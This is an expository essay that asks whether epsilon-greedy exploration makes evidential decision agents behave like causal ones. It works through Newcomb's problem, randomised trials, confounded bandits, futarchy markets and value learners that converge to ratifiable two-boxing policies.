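# Does exploration make evidential decision agents behave like causal ones?

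## What do evidential and causal decision theory disagree about, and why would an agent explore?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The usual method is to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree about which probabilities to use. EDT values an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken the action, while CDT values an action by what it brings about. The two valuations agree for most everyday choices but differ when an action is a sign of something it does not cause.

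The dispute also matters for machines that learn by trial and error. Such a machine usually starts without reliable probabilities and has to estimate them from a record of what it did and what it received. Acting at random some of the time changes that record, and can change whether the values the machine learns match evidential or causal decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), a person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor that was right 99% of the time in the past has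 already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. Nothing the person does now can change the contents.

Suppose that utility is simply dollars. For an evidential agent, the news "I one-boxed" makes it 99% likely that the opaque box is full, and the news "I two-boxed" makes it 1% likely:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
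- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential agent takes one box. A causal agent starts from the probability q that the box is full, and because the choice has no effect on the contents, q is the same whichever action the agent considers:

- one-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every value of q, so the causal agent takes both boxes without needing any opinion about the predictor.

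The conflict does not require a near-perfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability p, the evidential value of one-boxing is $1,000,000 × p and that of two-boxing is $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000, so one-boxing has the higher value when p exceeds 0.5005. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that a predictor barely better than chance is enough if the stakes are high enough. Their examples include employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy, and a predictor with access to an AI system's source code.

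One-boxers can point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the two-boxer's reply. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. Similarly, one-boxers got the million because the box in front of them was already full. The textbook also gives an example in which a friend knows what is in the opaque box and will signal which choice pays more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is full or empty, so the chooser may as well take both without waiting for the signal. An evidentialist can accept all this and still point out that people who follow the friend's advice tend to leave with $1,000.

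In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus, and blames this on a failure to ask how the predictor works. If it relies on statistical patterns in the kinds of people who choose each way, Neal thinks two-boxing is plainly right. If it faithfully simulates the chooser's thoughts, the chooser cannot tell whether they are the person or the simulation, and Neal argues that even CDT then favours one-boxing. Whether or not these verdicts are right, the predictor's method can matter as much as its accuracy.

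### Seeing an action and setting it

EDT picks the action a with the highest E[U | A=a], the expected payoff U given that the action A equals a. CDT picks the action with the highest E[U | do(A=a)], the expected payoff when something outside the system sets A to a. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) matches the plain conditional to seeing and the do-conditional to doing. A driver who asks how often cars that brake hard avoid a crash is asking about seeing, while one who asks what will happen if they brake hard now is asking about doing.

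A small diagram shows why the answers can differ. Let S be some hidden state of the world that influences both the action and the payoff:

A ← S → U

In Newcomb's problem S is the agent's disposition, the feature of its brain or code that the predictor examined. It influences the choice, and through the forecast it also influences what is in the box. (The action has its own arrow to the payoff as well, A → U, and both theories count that one.) Everitt and colleagues write the two expected utilities as sums over the possible hidden states, which come to this, with U(a, s) standing for the expected payoff of action a in state s:

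- E[U | A=a] = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)
- E[U | do(A=a)] = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

The two theories differ only in the weight on each state. The probability of a state, an action and a payoff occurring together is P(s) × P(a | s) × P(u | s, a), with one factor for each variable given the variables that point to it. Setting the action from outside deletes P(a | s), which erases the arrow from S to A. The action then carries no information about the state, so the state keeps its original probability P(s). Conditioning on the action keeps the arrow, so the action is evidence about which state produced it, and P(s | a) replaces P(s).

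Suppose that half of the people who face Newcomb's problem take only the opaque box. The opaque box is then full half of the time. Causal decision theory assigns $500,000 to one-boxing and $501,000 to two-boxing, while evidential decision theory assigns $990,000 and $11,000. If P(s | a) equalled P(s) for every state s, the two sums would match term by term and the theories would agree.

A medical case counts against EDT, which can look like the more profitable theory in Newcomb's problem. In this case, smoking is harmless and a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, as tobacco companies once suggested. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and supposes that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. The evidential value of smoking is then −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and that of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 = −2. So the evidential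 agent abstains, although this has no effect on the gene. If the action is instead set from outside, smoking and abstaining carry the same chance of cancer, so smoking is better by exactly 1.

Evidentialists reply with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, and the agent can notice that desire, then the desire screens off the action from the gene. This means that once the agent knows about the desire, neither the action nor the gene is evidence about the other. The two theories then agree that the agent should smoke. The defence works only for agents that can observe the relevant fact about themselves, and it is much less obvious what that fact would be in Newcomb's problem.

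### Actions the agent never takes

Both formulas require the agent to have the relevant probabilities. An evidential agent lacks some of them when it is certain that it will not take an action A, because the probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is then 0/0. A causal agent that already has a causal model avoids this problem, since the model specifies what each action would do whether or not the agent will ever take it.

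*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. Suppose the agent knows itself well enough to be sure that it will take the $5. The expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is then undefined, and the agent's procedure may assign it a low value. If so, the agent takes the $5, just as it was sure it would. More thinking will not necessarily correct the mistake, because nothing the agent observes contradicts its beliefs.

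This trap depends on the agent giving zero probability to taking the $10. The essay *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that if the agent gives that action any positive probability, its conditional estimate is exactly right. One remedy is therefore to define the missing value as the limit of the estimate as the action's probability shrinks towards zero. Everitt and colleagues more directly require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability.

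A positive probability is enough in the banknote case because the payoff depends only on the note. Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where it is not enough. An agent is confident that it always takes the left path, and it could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is malfunctioning, and malfunctioning agents tend to do badly. The conditional expectation is defined, but it describes the consequences of malfunctioning. If the agent goes left only for this reason, it makes a mistake and never learns whether the right path was better.

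Learning agents have the same problem. A simple learner estimates an action's value by dividing its total payoff from the action by the number of times it took it, which for an untried action is again 0/0. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this as one of its obstacles, under the heading "Untaken Actions are not Observable". Even a few tries may not be enough, because a learner that always takes whatever currently looks best may never return to the better action if its first attempt happens to go badly.

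The remedy is to deliberately take every action now and then. The simplest scheme is ε-greedy exploration, which is common in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards what to do. In each round, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, it lets a random device pick among all k actions, including the favoured one, with equal chances. The favoured action therefore has a total probability of 1 − ε + ε/k, and each of the others has ε/k (*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). With two actions and ε = 0.1, these are 95% and 5%. A round in which the device picks is an exploration round, and the action the agent takes in all other rounds is its settled choice.

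Exploration can lower the agent's reward, since the random device often picks something worse than the agent's best guess. In the analysis in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the exploration probability ε has to be smaller the longer the agent will run, roughly in proportion to the inverse cube root of the number of rounds. Demski and Garrabrant add the condition, more important here, that the agent must be unable to predict whether it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a separate situation and apply nothing it learns there to its ordinary choices.

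### Two averages from one record

An exploring agent's record mixes exploration rounds with settled ones, so the agent can estimate an action's payoff in two ways. The exploration-only estimate is the action's average payoff over the exploration rounds in which the agent took it. The all-rounds estimate is the average over every round in which the agent took it.

Suppose an agent plays 10,000 rounds of some two-action problem with ε = 0.1, and its settled choice is the first action throughout. It should expect about 9,000 settled rounds and 1,000 exploration rounds, with the device picking each action about 500 times. The agent takes the second action only when exploring, so both estimates of that action use the same 500 rounds and give the same number. For the first action the exploration-only estimate rests on 500 rounds and the all-rounds estimate on 9,500, of which 9,000 are settled.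 Any disagreement between the estimates must therefore concern the settled choice, and it arises only if that action pays differently when the agent settles on it than when the device happens to pick it. (If the settled choice changes along the way, the all-rounds estimates of both actions mix the two kinds of round.)

In ordinary reinforcement learning there is no such difference. A slot machine pays the same whether a player pulls the lever out of habit or because of a coin toss, so the two estimates converge to the same value, and the all-rounds estimate has the advantage of more data. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, stress that this assumes the environment responds to what the agent does and not to its policy, the probabilities with which it takes each action. Predictors break this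 assumption. Aryal and colleagues cite a result that, when predictors are present, agents that learn action values can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy.

In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft caused only by the agent's random device may be profitable, since the interviewer may fail to foresee it or see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. But a settled habit of stealing would keep the agent from being hired. An estimate of stealing's value based only on exploration rounds could therefore stay high indefinitely, while one based on all rounds would fall once stealing became the settled choice.

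MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could obtain each theory's values from data, and their methods clearly resemble the two estimates. For the evidential values, it is enough to observe what similar agents choose and receive in the same problem. The causal values require a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns the agents' actions. The experimenter must also be outside the system, so that a predictor could not have foreseen the assignments and filled the boxes accordingly.

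The exploration rounds look like a trial of this kind that the agent runs on itself. But the random device is part of the agent, so a predictor that can read the agent may also be able to read the device. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that the decision theory a reinforcement learner acquires depends on how it updates on its data. For an exploring agent, it also depends on the kind of predictor the agent faces, so the question is which of the two estimates gives the causal answer against each kind.

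## Why does choosing at random remove the correlation with a predictor?

When a coin toss picks an action, the action is no evidence about the agent's disposition, so evidential and causal decision theory give it the same value. An estimate based only on exploratory actions therefore gives the causal answer whenever the random device is unconnected to whatever determines the payoff.

### The argument step by step

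Let "explore" stand for the event that the random device picks the action in a given round. Let S again be the hidden state, and let U(a, s, explore) be the expected payoff of action a in state s during an exploration round. An evidential agent that knows it is in an exploration round can value action a like this:

1. By the ordinary rule for averaging over the possible states, E[U | A=a, explore] = Σ P(s | a, explore) × U(a, s, explore).
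2. The device is independent of S, so the action it picked leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged: P(s | a, explore) = P(s | explore).
3. Substituting this into the sum gives E[U | A=a, explore] = Σ P(s | explore) × U(a, s, explore).
4. If something outside the system had set the action instead, each state would also have kept its probability P(s | explore). The sum in step 3 is therefore E[U | do(A=a), explore] as well.

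In an exploration round, the random device removes the influence of S on A, which a causal theorist removes only in the causal model. So E[U | A=a, explore] = E[U | do(A=a), explore].

This equality covers only exploration rounds, but the agent mostly needs action values for the other rounds. Using the exploration estimate there requires two more equalities. Each hidden state must be as likely in exploration rounds as in the others, so P(s | explore) = P(s | not explore). The same action in the same state must also yield the same utility in both kinds of round, so U(a, s, explore) = U(a, s, not explore). If both hold, the exploration-only estimate also converges to the causal value for the other rounds.

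An estimate based only on exploration rounds does not converge to E[U | A=a, not explore], which is what an evidential agent would normally want to know in a round where it does not explore. In those rounds the agent's disposition determines its action, so one-boxing is excellent evidence that the box is full. An agent that ranks its actions by exploration-only estimates is using a different quantity from the one in EDT, and an evidentialist may well object.

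### Newcomb's problem with a coin

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem 10,000 times. In half of the rounds its settled choice is one-boxing, and in the other half it is two-boxing. (The record might pool many agents, or one agent might have changed its mind along the way.) The predictor reads the settled choice perfectly and fills the opaque box if and only if that choice is one-boxing. In 10% of rounds, a fair coin picks the action after the predictor has finished. The expected record looks like this:

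| Settled choice | What picked the action | Action taken | Opaque box | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing | the agent | one-boxing | full | 4,500 |
| one-boxing | the coin | one-boxing | full | 250 |
| one-boxing | the coin | two-boxing | full | 250 |
| two-boxing | the agent | two-boxing | empty | 4,500 |
| two-boxing | the coin | one-boxing | empty | 250 |
| two-boxing | the coin | two-boxing | empty | 250 |

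Over all rounds, the agent one-boxed 5,000 times and found the box full 4,750 times, which is 95%. It also two-boxed 5,000 times and found the box full 250 times, or 5%. The all-rounds estimates are therefore:

- one-boxing: 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000
- two-boxing: 0.05 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $51,000

In the coin's rounds alone, the agent took each action 500 times, and the box was full in 250 of them either way:

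- one-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

The exploration-only estimates differ by exactly $1,000, the amount in the transparent box. They are also the values CDT assigns when half the opaque boxes are full.

The agent explored in both calculations, so exploring is not enough to make a learner causal. The learner must also ignore its settled rounds when it estimates payoffs. If it uses all rounds and explores with probability ε, its estimate for one-boxing is higher than its estimate for two-boxing by $1,000,000 × (1 − ε) − $1,000. Two-boxing has the higher estimate only when ε exceeds 0.999, which leaves almost no settled rounds.

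Ignoring the settled rounds makes the comparison noisy. The opaque box holds either nothing or a million dollars, so with 500 rounds per action, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two averages by about $32,000, far more than two-boxing's $1,000 advantage. To make the advantage twice the size of the typical error, the agent would need about two million exploration rounds per action, or 40 million rounds in all. The agent could avoid this by also recording its settled choice in the coin's rounds. If that choice was one-boxing, the coin's picks pay exactly $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing, and if it was two-boxing, they pay $0 and $1,000.

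### What the argument assumes

Each step above relies on some fact about the device or its surroundings:

- Nothing that fixes the payoff can foresee the device's pick. Step 2 fails otherwise. If the predictor could foresee the coin and filled the box accordingly, explored one-boxing would pay $1,000,000 and explored two-boxing $1,000, and the exploration-only estimates would favour one-boxing.
- Nothing but the device influences the explored action. If the agent's disposition could veto the coin, the action would again be evidence about the disposition.
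- The environment does not react to exploration as such. An interviewer who overlooks a random theft but would never hire a habitual thief violates this condition, and so does a predictor that leaves the box empty whenever it expects the agent to randomise.
- Exploration rounds are typical rounds. If the agent explores only when little is at stake, its estimates describe low-stakes rounds.

The device must also be able to pick every action. Plausible decision problems can break any of these conditions.

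Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, prove a general version of the argument while studying whether language models confuse correlation with causation. They say an action on a variable X has "intervention independence" if the agent's control signal alone determines X and is independent of whatever normally causes X, including unmeasured noise. Their theorem is that such an action implements the do-operator, so after the agent sets X to x, every other variable Y has the distribution P(Y | do(X=x)). As a corollary, the agent can compare plain averages without adjusting for common causes. If the environment also stays the same over time and the agent can observe the outcomes, these averages converge to the true causal distribution.

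In Newcomb's problem, the normal cause of the action is the agent's disposition. Unlike a settled choice, a coin toss is a control signal independent of that disposition. The proof also assumes modularity, which means that replacing the mechanism behind one variable leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. A predictor that responds to the coin gives the control signal a second route to the payoff, and modularity rules out such routes by definition. Chang and Geng's example of failure is an agent that "intervenes" on a language model by rephrasing its prompt to the same model, so that the process under study also carries out the intervention.

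### The randomised trial

The same reasoning lies behind the randomised trial, which the statistician Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s and 1930s. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, Fisher wanted to know how much pesticides increased crop yields. Farmers tended to apply them to their best land, so the treated plots would have yielded more even without them. Fisher therefore chose at random which plots got the pesticide.

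The difference can be large in practice. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner and richer, and they smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all, according to *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), an essay by the blogger Dynomight. Someone who bought supplements because of the 56% figure would be reasoning like the evidential agent that gives up smoking because smoking is evidence of a harmful gene.

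Bareinboim and colleagues describe a trial as a learner that picks actions uniformly at random for a fixed number of rounds, then always takes whichever did best. An ε-greedy agent instead spreads its random rounds throughout its run. The experimenter knows that every early round was random, but this agent needs a label on each round showing whether the randomizing device picked the action. Without the labels, it can calculate only the estimate from all rounds together.

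### A casino that exploits its gamblers' inclinations

A trial estimates the average effect of an action, which can hide large differences between cases. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives the standard illustration. In machine learning, a bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. A confounder is a common cause of the action and the payoff.

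In their example, a casino finds out that two things predict which of two slot machines a gambler will play: whether the gambler is drunk, and whether the machine's lights are blinking. The gamblers are unaware of this. The casino installs machines that detect both facts and adjust the chance of winning. All four combinations are equally common:

| Gambler | Lights | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Gambler's inclination |
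|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | not blinking | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| sober | blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| drunk | not blinking | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| drunk | blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so state inspectors pay random gamblers to play a random machine. Averaging the four rows of either machine's column gives 30%, so the casino passes.

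The inspectors' 30% is the causal value of each machine, E[U | do(A=a)], and the 15% is the expected value given that an ordinary gambler played it, E[U | A=a]. Choosing at random breaks the link between the gambler's state and the machine, and it doubles the gambler's winnings. But neither set of figures favours one machine over the other. In simulations on the casino's machines, several standard bandit algorithms, including ε-greedy, did no better than a coin toss, however long they ran, because they were comparing two machines with the same 30% value.

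A gambler who always plays against their inclination wins 45% of the time. For example, a sober gambler facing steady lights is drawn to Machine 1, which pays 10%, and would do better on Machine 2, which pays 50%. In every row, the gambler is drawn to the worse machine. Choosing by coin flip wins 30% of the time, the average of 15% for following the inclination and 45% for defying it, because the coin makes the gambler do each half of the time. Randomising stops the inclination from influencing the choice, but it also discards the gambler's only evidence about the hidden state.

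Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl recover this evidence by having the gambler stop just before playing, note which machine they were about to choose, and only then pick one at random. This gives a separate payout estimate for each combination of inclination and action. Their algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a range of plausible payout rates for every option, draws one rate from each range, and plays the option with the highest draw. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the variant estimates the payouts for following an inclination by observing ordinary gamblers, so it needs to learn only the others by trial. Plain Thompson sampling ignores the inclination, and its total shortfall relative to the best strategy keeps growing at a constant rate.

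Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that can use the inclination does at least as well as the best policy that ignores it, because the first policy can also ignore it. The two do equally well if the inclination is unrelated to what each action would pay. They can also tie when it is related, as in the Newcomb example with the coin. The settled choice in that example reveals whether the box is full, but two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case, so knowing this does not change which action is better.

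The two theories agree in the casino if the gambler knows their own inclination. The drink and the lights affect the choice only through the inclination, so once the gambler has noted it, the choice gives no further evidence about either. The inclination screens off the choice from the hidden state, much as the felt desire does in the tickle defence. Defying the inclination therefore has the same evidential and causal value, 45%. Tossing a coin also makes the theories agree, because the choice then carries no information about the hidden state, but a gambler who knows the inclination can use that information and do 15 percentage points better here.

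Clinics rarely have the same freedom. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) adapts the casino example to medicine. Rich patients are healthier in general and always take the treatment, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. If a device randomly assigns "no treatment" to a rich patient, that patient takes the treatment anyway, which breaks the condition that nothing but the device influences the explored action. The treatment then looks better than it is, because the patients who took it include all of the rich ones. Overruling the patients would restore the condition, but is often impossible or unethical. The paper instead proposes recording who complied with the assignment, which gives a partial view of the hidden differences between patients.

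### Learning from an expert who knows more

Some learners start from a record of someone else's choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, shows how this can go wrong, using an example with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model then learns from a record that shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

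When the expert opens a box, the model correctly predicts with probability 1 that the prize is inside. When the model picks a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 or box 2 with equal probability. It then conditions on its own pick as if the expert had made it, and so assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, when the right probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and suggest that something similar happens when a language model treats a sentence it has just generated as evidence that the sentence is true.

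Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. The expert's knowledge is a common cause of the box opened and the prize found, and the do-operator removes its influence on the action:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | s, a) × P(s) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The two ways of updating also give different results after a mistake. Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. If it conditions on its own action, this outcome had probability zero, so its updated belief about the prize's location is 0/0, which is undefined. If it treats the action as an intervention, its updated belief is that the prize is in box 2. In longer problems, a model that treats its actions as interventions can sample a hidden state from its current beliefs and act as the expert would in that state. This is Thompson sampling again. Ortega and colleagues report that it converges to the expert's policy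 under broad conditions.

The calculation needs two things that are missing from the expert's record. One is P(prize | s, a) for a wrong choice, which is missing because the expert never opens the wrong box. The other is the causal order. As Ortega and colleagues point out, the model's certainty would be justified if opening a box determined where the prize went. Random choice provides both. If a coin picks the box, the record includes frogs, and the share of frogs shows whether the prize was in place beforehand, so the learner doesn't need a causal diagram. But the learner still has to separate the coin's rounds from the rest. If a coin replaced the expert in 10% of rounds, the estimated chance of finding the prize would be 95% using all rounds and 50% using only the coin's rounds. This is the same structure as in the Newcomb example, with the expert's knowledge in place of the agent's disposition.

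A record made entirely of the coin's rounds would show that each box holds the prize half of the time, but not what the expert knows or that a better policy exists. If the learner can observe what the expert was told, it can use the whole record, because that information screens off the choice of box from the prize's location, and conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction.

The deluded model may not be a good example of evidential reasoning. An evidential agent wants the probability of the prize given that *it* picked box 1, and it knows that nobody told it where the prize was. The 100% figure applies to informed experts. The example therefore counts against borrowing other people's conditional probabilities, which EDT does not require an agent to do.

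### Markets that settle only on random decisions

The problem also arises in prediction markets, where real people trade. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price is roughly the probability they assign to the event. A conditional market cancels all trades unless some other event happens first. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system of government in which voters decide what they want and conditional markets determine which policies would achieve it.

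Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional market estimates P(outcome | decision), whereas a decision maker needs P(outcome | do(decision)). Suppose traders think a company would do slightly better with a new chief executive, but have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates the current one and would damage the company to hurt him. A firing would confirm the rumour, so the share price conditional on a firing could be low even though the firing itself would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) made the same point a decade earlier, using an example in which the leadership of North Korea influences both who wins an American election and whether a nuclear attack follows.

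That earlier post suggested committing absolutely to whatever the market favours, so that only the price can influence the decision. Dynomight replies with an example involving two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The coin with the more expensive contract is flipped, and trades on the other are cancelled. Coin A is the better bet, but a clever trader pays more for coin B. If other traders work out that coin B always lands tails, its price will drop and the trader will get a refund. If they work out that it always lands heads, the contract will pay $1.

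Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, set up this market, and the price of coin B rose to 90%. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025) reports the result but questions how much it tells us about real policies, because traders seldom know the odds so precisely and the crucial fact rarely comes out just before a market closes. This is a reasonable point about how often the problem will be severe, but it does not show that the absolute commitment solves the problem, since that commitment was in force in Bailey's market.

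Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts cannot solve the problem. In any market that cancels trades when the final price is below some threshold, two traders could agree about everything that happens above the threshold and disagree about what would have happened below it. They would still value the contracts equally, because no payout depends on the cases below the threshold, so the market cannot reveal the difference in their beliefs. An agent that never takes an action learns nothing about that action for much the same reason.

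The theorem does not apply to a random decision, which sometimes goes ahead even when the price is low. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recalls a 2006 scheme in which the decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, tosses a coin to decide whether to change the policy. The useful prices are those of contracts that stand only if both dice show a one. They are exploration-only estimates with ε equal to 1/36, except that traders supply them in advance, without waiting for a long record. With Dynomight's coins, a trader who knew only the stated odds would pay 60 cents for coin A and 59 cents for coin B. A low price would no longer bring a refund, so the trader would have no reason to pay extra for the trick coin. If traders then learned which version coin B was, its price would rise to $1 or fall to zero, as it should.

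In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson argues that the bias arises only if the decision reflects information that the price does not. He therefore thinks randomising is not always necessary, and that it is enough to let insiders trade and to announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand. This is a screening-off argument. If the price already reflects everything the decision maker knows, the decision adds no news. The argument depends on whether a real board would ever reveal that much, whereas a die roll works even if it does not.

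Randomising has considerable drawbacks. The dice scheme cancels all the useful trades in 35 of every 36 decisions, which leaves traders little reason to do careful research, and it settles the remaining one by coin toss, whatever the evidence. The scheme also excludes what a deliberate decision reveals about whoever makes it. That is right for a board choosing what to do, but an investor deciding whether to keep the shares needs this information, because a firing that the board chose for its own reasons is evidence about the board.

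Hanson's milder proposal is to randomly reject 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, because he thinks withholding a good change does much less harm than imposing a bad one. He expects this to give sound estimates of what happens without a change, and accepts that the estimates for adopted changes may still be biased. A commenter on the post asks whether the contracts would also have to depend on the rejection having been random. It seems they would, because otherwise the price would reflect both random rejections and those the decision maker had reasons for, giving an all-rounds estimate.

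## What does an exploring value learner do on Newcomb's problem?

In the earlier examples, the data were complete before anyone calculated an average. An agent that learns as it goes generates its own data. Its estimates determine its next choice, the predictor responds to what the agent has become likely to do, and the resulting payoff changes the estimates again. Knowing which action a given set of data favours is therefore not enough to predict the agent's behaviour, which may settle into a different pattern or never settle.

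A value learner keeps an estimate of each action's reward, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally explores. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved the main results about such agents in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021).

### Payoffs that depend on the policy

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues let the reward and next state depend on the agent's policy as well, and call the result a Newcomblike decision process. The same action can then yield different rewards depending on how likely the agent was to take it.

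Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small numbers. The transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If p is the probability that the agent's policy one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability p:

| Action | Box full (probability p) | Box empty (probability 1 − p) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| two-boxing | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10p |

A predictor could produce these odds by running a copy of the agent's program once, with fresh random numbers, and filling the box if the copy one-boxes. Such a predictor knows the probability of each action but not which one the agent will take. Bell and colleagues consider this more realistic for AI than a predictor that foresees the action itself, because someone with the source code can work out the probabilities even when the program draws fresh random numbers. Neal credits a similar predictor to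 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and points out that its accuracy can be as low as 1/2, which happens when the agent one-boxes with probability 1/2. Other predictors, including the one in Nozick's original paper, withhold the money from anyone who randomises.

The policy as a whole earns the average of the two payoffs, weighted by how often it takes each action:

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

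An agent that always one-boxes therefore earns 10 per round, and one that always two-boxes earns 5. Raising p, the probability of one-boxing, raises the agent's average income. But at every value of p, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. An agent with p = 0.8 averages 8 when it one-boxes, 13 when it two-boxes, and 9 overall. If it responds to the gap by two-boxing more often, p falls, and so do both payoffs.

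### Why a value learner can settle only on two-boxing

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. With these payoffs, two-boxing is optimal whatever the agent's policy is, so the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, which is also the worst policy available.

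The proof is by contradiction, illustrated here with the numbers above. Suppose the learner settled permanently at p = 0.8. It would keep taking both actions, so its estimates would approach the true averages of 8 and 13. Once both estimates were within 2 of the truth, two-boxing would have the higher one. The learner would then two-box except when exploring, and p would fall far below 0.8, contradicting the assumption that it had settled there. The same argument works for every p above zero. At p = 0, one-boxing yields 0 and two-boxing yields 5, so the learner has no reason to move away.

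In general, suppose an action is worse than the best one by a margin δ under the policy the learner is converging to. As the learner's estimates become accurate, the action's estimated value will eventually be at least δ/2 below the best action's. The learner's probability of taking it then shrinks to zero, so the final policy gives it zero probability.

The theorem requires the learner to become greedy in the limit, meaning that the probability of its taking an action with a clearly lower estimated value goes to zero. It also requires the learner's estimates to become accurate whenever its policy converges. The usual reinforcement learning rules meet this second condition if the learner tries every action infinitely often, gives each new payoff a suitably shrinking weight, and faces payoffs that vary continuously with its policy. The exploration probability ε therefore has to shrink towards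 zero, but slowly enough that the learner never stops exploring.

If the learner does stop exploring, the conclusion is weaker. Bell and colleagues show that the actions the final policy still takes must then pay the same, but actions it has abandoned could pay more. A policy that takes only one action meets this condition trivially. A learner that one-boxes from the start and never learns what two-boxing pays can therefore one-box forever, earning 10 per round, which is 5 more than it would earn if it knew.

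The ratifiable policy is the same for a weak predictor as for a strong one. Aryal and colleagues use payoffs of 1 and 10 and a predictor with accuracy α, which reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α), where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. This equals p when α is 1, and 1/2 whatever the agent does when α is 0.5. One-boxing is the better policy when α exceeds 0.55, and their own agent, which scores whole policies, takes one box. But two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy even when α is 1, because the prediction is independent of which action the agent samples from its policy, so for any given policy two-boxing earns 1 more at every level of accuracy.

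Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against the learner. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability because cases like Newcomb's had convinced him that the best act is not always the one with the highest evidential value. He wanted a test that would handle such cases within his evidential theory. By that standard, the value learner settles on the right act, although it only averages its payoffs and does not test for ratifiability.

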